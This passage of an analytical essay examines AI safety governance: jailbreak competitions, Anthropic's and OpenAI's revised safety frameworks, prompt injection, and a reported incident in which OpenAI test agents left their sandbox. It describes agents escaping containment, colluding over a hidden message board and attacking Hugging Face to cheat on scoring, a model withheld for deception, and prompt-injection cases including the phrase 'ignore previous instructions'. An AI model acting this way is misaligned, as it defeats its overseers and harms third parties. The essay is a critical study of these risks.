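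A safeguard should also survive attacks by outsiders with an incentive to break it. To test this, Gray Swan runs public competitions with cash prizes. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of breaking the most resistant model and six for the least resistant. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so skilled attackers would need fewer tries.

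The developer should then state the remaining failure rate and the test conditions. Customers learn almost nothing from the statement "We have added protections against prompt injection," but if they know that one planted instruction in 200 still works, they can decide whether to give an agent access to a bank account. People can also compare the figure with next year's, so an increase is less likely to go unnoticed.

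Finally, the developer should decide before testing begins what result would stop the deployment. For example, a company might commit to withholding an agent if outside testers can make it send money in more than one attempt in 1,000. If the company would release the agent whatever the testers found, the test may still help engineers fix bugs, but it can't prevent a bad release. Several AI companies have promised to stop in certain circumstances, though they may not keep those promises.

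These tests could also become paperwork. In a comment on Scholl's post, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces extreme risks from AI. Another reader compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, after they have decided what to do. A supporter replied that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to attack. Both are probably right about some researchers, which is a reason to rely more on attacks by outsiders than on forms developers complete themselves.

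The first test is also hard to apply to rare disasters. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure whether a filter has reduced their number. That alone doesn't make the filter theater. Its developer can still report how often testers got past it and admit that its effect on real attacks is unknown.

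## Company safety policies and the pressure to pause

A company that promises to stop usually does so in its frontier safety framework, a published policy on what safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. But a company can rewrite its framework, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised theirs to give themselves more freedom to proceed with risky systems.

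That could be complacency. The companies may also have written bad rules when the technology was new and later corrected them, or they may know the danger well but fear losing to a rival. The published texts offer only limited help in telling these explanations apart.

### The accident mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues think the four mechanisms from the accident investigations are more dangerous in AI companies, because all four operate there at once.

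Production pressure comes from a handful of companies competing to be first, and rivalry between the United States and China adds to it. Anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay. Past success gives false assurance, because each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, more capable one. Structural secrecy arises when a safety team documents a problem but has no power over the release. Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that the companies put products before safety.

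They consider weak independent oversight perhaps the furthest along of the four problems. An AI company writes its own safety framework, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. People learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. NASA at least had mature procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, whereas even the oldest of the leading AI companies is little more than a decade old.

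This argument is mainly about conditions. Barkett and colleagues present their paper as conceptual, and they don't trace any single AI safety limit the way Vaughan followed one seal through years of approvals. They also admit that the comparison has weaknesses, including that warning signs are hard to recognize in an AI model and that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't prevent normalization while the organization stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to claim than to verify.

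They propose a partial test of whether companies are learning or normalizing risk. If companies are learning, policy revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds that trigger safeguards. If companies are normalizing risk, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. These revisions should also make the wording more permissive and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors.

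### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had to reach a higher level before it could go ahead with more dangerous models. A passage quoted in PC Gamer required a temporary halt to training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures."

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

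On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

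Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post on the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available.
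- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favor competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

The last reason most closely matches the suspicion that accepting imperfect safety weakens the pressure to stop. A company that can't build a safeguard can hold back the system that needs it or go ahead without it. Anthropic's old policy pointed to holding the system back, subject to its exception. The new policy allows the company to go ahead if it publishes its reasoning about the risk.

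Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to journalists. Firstpost reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic was also getting close to one of its own limits, a threshold for models that could automate AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In a February 10 entry in its online revision log, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one and no longer committed the company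 to making the detailed case.

Moving a limit just before reaching it looks a lot like what NASA did with its seals. But Anthropic had already promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one on the same day as the February 10 entry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also spent about a year pushing for it, so the approaching threshold may not have been the cause.

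In arguing for the change, Karnofsky describes a problem that critics often overlook. If a company has promised to stop when a model is dangerous, its staff have a reason not to admit that it is. He said he had felt strong pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments. Without an automatic pause, it may be easier to report a high risk honestly, but the company can then carry on despite that risk.

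The new policy does require more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains its decisions to proceed. If Anthropic bases such a decision partly on how its risk compares with that of competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This resembles formal risk acceptance in US defense programs, except that nobody in Anthropic's process represents the people exposed to the risk.

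Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, then came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about that than to retain a promise the company would break. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

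### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the change, connects it to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly.

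Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has such a system. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. OpenAI said the last two conditions were meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic had broadened its own similar exception for careless rivals six months earlier.

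The reasoning is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If a rival's unguarded model will already help anyone plan a cyberattack, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead, so OpenAI's strict filter prevents less harm than it used to. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger no matter how many other such models exist.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly the framework binds OpenAI. They checked it against a list of 24 categories of AI risk, using a scale on which a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that it requests evaluation of some risks in three categories but doesn't demand evaluation of any. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group,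 or decide without consulting it. The board can reverse the decision, but the framework doesn't oblige it to.

Coggins and colleagues also object to OpenAI dropping the labels "low" and "medium" for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said those levels had played no practical part in its safety work. They interpret the change as encouraging the release of medium-risk systems. That interpretation seems too strong, since OpenAI had already released a model rated medium under the old labels. Dropping the labels may still leave the public less informed about risks below the top levels.

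The paper's main conclusion is correct, but any voluntary policy would probably get the same result, because the paper defines a demand as something nobody can work around, and a company can always work around a document it wrote itself. The paper also counts chief executive Sam Altman among the leaders of the board's safety committee, citing the 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, although he left it later that year. The analysis shows what OpenAI could do without breaking its rules, but it can't be used to predict what the company will do.

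### Applying the test

The two best-known revisions are part of a longer series. This table lists seven, mostly from Anthropic, because it publishes a detailed log.

| Date | Change | Effect | Reason given, or what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and broadened its exception for careless rivals | Looser | It had finished a round three days late, and wanted to avoid rushed tests |
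| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programs, but stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | It found that capabilities didn't fall neatly into levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI added its clause about rivals | Looser | A rival might release a dangerous system |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to stop | Looser | It judged that insiders added little risk; it first activated these safeguards the same month |
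| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Competition, ambiguous tests and unreachable safeguards |
| April 2026 | Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stricter | It gave no reason in its log |
| July 2026 | Anthropic guaranteed full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, but required itself to disclose redactions | Mixed | The company was growing and some information was highly sensitive |

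The prediction about competitors was fairly accurate, since provisions for adjusting to rivals did become more entrenched. Anthropic's narrow emergency exception of 2023 became a broad one in 2024. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025, and in 2026 competition was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy.

The prediction about timing is less accurate. Anthropic rewrote its policy in anticipation of a competitive problem that it admitted had not happened yet. Several other changes came after a company found a rule hard to meet or define, which is neither a competitive event nor quite the safety information that Barkett and colleagues had in mind. After the three-day delay, for example, Anthropic judged that missing its own standard had done little harm, and relaxed the standard. A critic could call that a small case of normalization of deviance, though a defender could call it learning,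 since better tests can take longer and Anthropic disclosed the lapse.

Timing is also weak evidence because AI companies release models so often. If rivals release an important model every three weeks on average, at irregular intervals, about three-quarters of all dates will fall within 30 days after a release. Most revisions would then come soon after a rival's release even if companies chose their dates at random. A proper test would compare the revisions with randomly chosen dates and cover every company that has a framework. The people rating each change as stricter or looser should not know when it happened. Even then, they might disagree about the ratings. Williams and Freund came to disagree with their own first impressions.

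Even a strong link to competition wouldn't show that the risk had become normalized, because competitors may take it knowingly, as in the racing model. Anthropic openly described the danger, explained why it would not commit to stopping alone, and changed its policy through a formal process. That is closer to deliberately accepting a risk under competitive pressure than to drifting into it. The test can distinguish learning from competition, but Barkett and colleagues would need other evidence to show that people inside the companies had stopped seeing the danger.

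### When OpenAI stopped

Safety standards did not simply loosen in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in an unreleased model called Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development, as its framework required, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

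Eleven days later the company disclosed a broader pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

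Both steps came after OpenAI had received safety information, as the learning explanation predicts. The company had its own test results for Astra, and in July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underscored the urgency. OpenAI also acted without waiting for its rivals, and said it would keep doing so until the industry agreed on shared standards.

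The pause was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model was initially available only to a limited set of organizations. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". NASA failed to draw this inference from 24 successful flights.

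OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by then, saying that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a sensible reason to revise it, but it means that both companies began changing their rules as the strictest ones were starting to matter. Whether OpenAI was applying what it had learned or weakening its rules will depend on whether the new version would still have required it to slow Astra down.

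OpenAI's next decision was a stronger sign of restraint. In late September it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. A company that had come to treat such behavior as normal would probably have released the model.

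The decision cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Jackson gives the company credit but objects that a private business should not make this choice alone. If OpenAI had released the model instead, outsiders might never have learned how close the decision was.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. This is encouraging, since overstepping a task was one of the reasons for withholding its predecessor. But a low score on 25 scenarios doesn't show what OpenAI changed between the two versions or whether the newer model is also less deceptive.

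### What the documents leave out

A company's public statement may not give all its reasons for a decision. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise are plausible, and they would also be convenient for a company that just wanted to keep selling better models. OpenAI's pause may have served other purposes besides caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but would have lost more researchers without a pause.

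Good motives and commercial ones can lead to the same decision, and the people who make it may not know which mattered more. The *Challenger* investigators could read internal memos and question the engineers under oath. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the accounts of former employees, several of whom say standards eroded as successive releases went well. Those accounts would help, but people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, just as the engineers who testified about *Challenger* were mostly those who had opposed the launch.

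The texts also can't show whether dropping the promise to pause changed Anthropic's behavior. Williams and Freund argue that even if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have used its exception or found another way to continue. If they are right, the rewrite changed the company's wording more than its behavior. If the promise would have made managers hesitate before a dangerous release, removing it was a real loss, but no document can show that a pause would have happened.

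### Whether one company should pause alone

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision on pausing. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

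Anthropic proposed a global pause in June 2026, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development. But in August, days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its own most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not responding to OpenAI's pause after saying it wanted one.

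These positions are consistent if a lone pause gives up influence without lowering the total risk. For the total not to fall, something else must change when the company pauses. Suppose four companies are building similar systems, and the most careful has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year while each of the others has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the total is about 9.6%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 8.7%.

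The pause does harm only if it makes the other companies more dangerous, which could happen if they stop copying the careful company's safeguards or if its best engineers move to a reckless rival. If each remaining company's risk rises from 3% to 3.5%, the total risk becomes about 10.1%, which is higher than before the pause. The break-even point is about 3.3%. If the pause instead leads one of the three rivals to stop too, the total falls to about 5.9%. The disagreement is about how competitors would respond, because even a small response in either direction outweighs the pause's direct effect.

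Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influence to lose. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first, and some companies added filters for biological weapons that resemble its own. But influence can also spread weaker standards. Williams and Freund worry that others will use the February rewrite as an excuse to drop their own promises without adding new disclosure.

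They also think a pause could work as a signal, because a company that gives up revenue over a risk is more believable than one that publishes a worrying report and releases the model anyway. Karnofsky doubts that this would work while the evidence is ambiguous. If a company can't show that the danger is high, governments and rivals may treat its pause as a false alarm and ignore a later one. OpenAI's two-week pause gives some support to both views. Anthropic didn't stop in response, but OpenAI still released a leading model soon afterwards, although a year-long pause would be a very different test.

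The argument against pausing unilaterally has a weakness regardless of these estimates, because every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals. If they all reason as Anthropic does, none will pause, including those that are wrong about how careful they are. A company that judges its own influence also profits from continuing, so someone else should check its judgment. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

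A company can avoid part of the problem by promising to stop if its rivals do. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic keeps its commitment to match competitors that have all contained their catastrophic risks, and says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The commitment to match competitors takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor's safety. To provide that evidence, competitors would have to let someone inspect their systems, and each company currently decides how much outsiders may see.

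## Records from deployed AI systems and internal testing

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI each acknowledged publicly that prompt injection may never go away. The following July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, about six weeks after OpenAI's staff first noticed warning signs. People had openly accepted the weakness to prompt injection, but it is doubtful that anyone accepted the risk of the break-in, because work continued while the people in charge didn't know about some of the warnings.

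### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Databases once had a similar problem. In the 1990s, people discovered that when a website looked up customers by name, a visitor could type database code into the name box, and a carelessly written site would run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language many databases use. Programmers can prevent it by sending the database the command and the name separately, so that it treats the name as text to search for, even if it looks like code.

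In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and any email or web page it has to read as one run of text, and it predicts what comes next. His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview. Nothing in how the model works gives the recruiter's instructions priority over the applicant's.

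Developers can make prompt injection attacks harder by labeling outside material as data or by training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. But the model still has to determine which text to treat as instructions, a judgment that a database running a properly written query doesn't have to make. Filters can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword the request in endless ways.

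The lack of a complete defense against prompt injection is a practical limit of current models, and nobody has proved that such a defense is impossible. David C thought it "very possible", though, that nobody would ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that programmers can prevent SQL injection.

### A condition on accepting the risk

In his article, David C tells organizations that prompt injection will remain a residual risk. He adds that if a system's security can't tolerate that risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. Accepting the limit therefore doesn't justify every deployment, and for some products it means not building them.

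To apply this condition, a developer has to work out how bad a successful attack could be. David C recommends assuming that an attacker can use every tool the model can use. Under that assumption, a program that only summarizes public news articles might produce a false summary, while an agent that reads email from strangers and can make payments might empty a bank account.

He puts more trust in limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. For example, ordinary software could refuse any payment to a new account, however convincing the email that requested it. He also likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022. Under this rule, when a model reads material from someone, its permissions drop to those of that person. For instance, an assistant that has read a stranger's email can do no more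 than the stranger could.

The rule is simple, but it would rule out much of what people want from agents. For example, a business owner may want an agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them, which requires it to act on other people's text with the owner's permissions. Someone has to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk. The Centre can advise companies on that decision, but a company eager to release a product can repeat the part about prompt injection being unavoidable and ignore the condition.

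David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had fixed the problem. The attacks are now rare because developers adopted safer defaults, but they did so only after a decade of breaches had done a great deal of damage. He fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, which, unlike SQL injection, has no complete fix.

### OpenAI's case for continuous hardening

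Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI argued it could keep reducing the risk by finding attacks before criminals do.

OpenAI trained a language model to find attacks that work on its agent. The attacking model writes a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI uses the attacks that worked to train new versions of the agent to resist them and to improve its other safeguards.

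In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI has some advantages over outside attackers. It can read the agent's full reasoning, which it doesn't show to the public, and it has a lot of computing power. It can also discourage criminals without stopping every attack. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 to find a working attack and takes $50 from each of 100 victims before OpenAI blocks it, for a profit of $4,000. If hardening raises the cost of finding the attack to $10,000, the attacker loses $5,000 instead.

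But attacks can still be profitable if agents gain access to more valuable things. If each victim now loses $2,000, the attacker makes a profit even at the higher cost, and would do so with only six victims. Defenses therefore have to improve as people give their agents more permissions. A company that cites its better defenses as a reason to grant more permissions could cancel out the whole improvement.

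OpenAI's post describes a new class of attacks and an update to resist them, but doesn't give the attacks' success rate before or after the update. Readers can't tell whether the update stopped most of these attacks or only a few. This makes it hard to decide whether a particular use meets the Centre's condition.

OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out of websites when the agent doesn't need their accounts, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as letting the agent handle their email however it sees fit. This is good advice, but it makes users part of the safeguard, and the experiments on vigilance suggest that many will stop reading the requests after approving enough harmless ones. OpenAI eventually wants people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but for now it is asking them to remain suspicious of the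 agent while using it.

### When nothing goes visibly wrong

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who thinks the industry is already becoming complacent. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems take consequential actions even though the systems don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. Nothing bad happens most of the time, so companies decide that "it worked last time" and relax their precautions or stop having people check the actions. He says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison had the same worry, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

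The comparison with *Challenger* is loose because NASA departed from its own standard for the seals. An AI company that has always said its agent can be fooled hasn't done that when someone fools it. The standard Rehberger has in mind comes from the security profession, which learned from problems like SQL injection not to let untrusted text trigger actions. A young industry may be reckless not to have adopted that standard, but it hasn't drifted from it.

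Drift would be easier to identify in a company's decisions about its own checks. Suppose a company at first requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes, then only payments above $100, and eventually none. If the success rate of attacks in its tests fell from 5% to 0.05% over the same period, the change may be reasonable. If it dropped the checks only because no customer had complained, it did what Rehberger describes. He says this is common, but the passage Willison quotes gives no specific company as an example.

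Harm depends on how many attacks criminals attempt as well as how often they succeed, so a year without visible harm may reflect a lack of interest among criminals and doesn't show that attacks usually fail. If 1% of attempts against an AI agent succeed and criminals make 200 attempts a month, about two will work. If they discover that the attacks are profitable and make 200,000 attempts a month, about 2,000 will work, even though the agent is no weaker than before.

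Some successful attacks may go unnoticed. A user who asks for a summary of an email may receive a good one and never learn that the agent also forwarded a private document. The company that runs the agent might find out from its logs, but outsiders usually can't read them. Regularly published figures for attempted and successful attacks and money lost would be much better evidence than a scary demonstration or a lack of news reports. Customers could then see whether losses were rising faster than use.

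### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, describes what staff noticed and when.

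In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, although agents in many of the training runs were supposed to work separately. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's account doesn't explain what the team did in response to either.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a message board and trying to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

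Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal software service. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline that day and canceled the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6, they had closed the known routes of attack and reported a flaw to the software's maker.

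Rebuilding the service also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

Cybersecurity testing resumed on July 7, and early the next day agents were back on the internet. Over the following days, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated to break into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

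Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found evidence connecting their agents to the attack, which OpenAI announced the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for a week.

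The company published two slightly different judgments of its own performance on August 26. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the shorter summary that they "should have". The summary's wording is an admission of a mistake, while the report's might mean only that an earlier response was possible.

### Earlier warnings from employees

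Some OpenAI employees had worried about security long before the tests went wrong. In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation, which also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

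In response, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some of its research.

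Reuters reported in November that OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 (carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

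These complaints were mostly about the risk that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's secrets, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate under strict controls and invests heavily in security. The Reuters report suggests that security often came second to speed, but it doesn't show that anyone foresaw an escape by test agents. The emails about monitoring are much closer to what went wrong in July.

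### Why the testing continued

Normalization of deviance fits one part of what happened. On June 27, staff investigated a warning sign, judged that the work could go on, and continued, much as in the cycle Vaughan found at NASA. The test itself may have made this easier, because ExploitGym's tasks involve breaking into software and OpenAI already knew that its agents often tried to cheat. Staff might have seen an attack as normal behavior for the test.

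The theory fits July less well. People normalize a problem by getting used to it, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board. They also responded firmly to the problem they did find, taking the service offline the same day. The events covered only about six weeks, whereas NASA flew with damaged seals for more than four years. The case for normalization would be stronger if on-call staff had already dismissed a series of similar alerts, each a little worse than the last.

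Many security specialists see plain negligence in OpenAI's failure to monitor these tests, which involved powerful models with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. If the Times report is right, executives had also heard a warning about monitoring and put the schedule first. That would be a deliberate choice, although they may not have realized how dangerous it was.

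OpenAI says in its defense that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That justifies not expecting those particular flaws, but it doesn't explain why the monitors were missing. Monitors are most useful when another safeguard has failed in an unexpected way.

Poor communication also played a part, since the team that noticed the problem in May knew something the leaders in July did not. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about when to report a concern and which teams must respond. But the responders on June 27 had already connected the message board to the test, and staff still advised letting it run. With better communication, leaders might have received that reassurance along with the facts. The company needed someone to recognize that the facts were alarming, as well as a way to report them.

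OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization, and says that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. This helps explain why the July repairs failed. Closing the known routes and canceling stolen credentials is a sensible response to an ordinary intruder. But this intrusion came from the company's own test, which staff started again after fixing particular flaws, and the agents were still inclined to look for others.

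The novelty of the attack is a weaker excuse for the decision on June 27, because by then staff had seen agents communicating and moving where they shouldn't. The test was no longer contained, and staff could have stopped it without predicting a new kind of attack.

These explanations can all be partly true. Negligence best explains why nobody was watching the agents closely, and poor communication and novelty explain why the July response was too narrow. Normalization is a plausible explanation for the June decision but is hard to establish from one choice. No version of events looks much like formal risk acceptance, because the leaders who allowed testing to resume didn't understand that the agents' cooperation posed a risk.

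### Whether visible incidents bring correction

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between those who see the incident as an alignment failure and those who see it as a basic security failure. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known control methods would have prevented the attack. But they expect those methods to fall behind as agents improve unless companies invest in better ones. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

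They find some reassurance in how early the problem became public. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done and still far from able to cause serious harm, yet the public reacted fiercely. If dangerous behavior usually appears this way, society will have chances to correct it before a catastrophe. The reaction directly challenges the idea that people get used to failures, because a fairly small failure made many people more worried.

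OpenAI's response supports them to some extent. It stopped using the main model involved and later paused some training of its newest models. After a serious alert, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This means staff must justify continuing, whereas in June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it.

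This kind of rule doesn't have to disrupt much work. Suppose OpenAI gets 300 serious alerts a year and staff can dismiss 90% of them within half an hour. They would have to pause 30 activities a year. If each pause lasted a day, the company would lose 30 days of work spread over many projects, which seems a small loss for preventing one serious attack. The company would lose more work if staff could rarely tell false alarms from real ones, and they might then feel pressure to dismiss alerts too easily.

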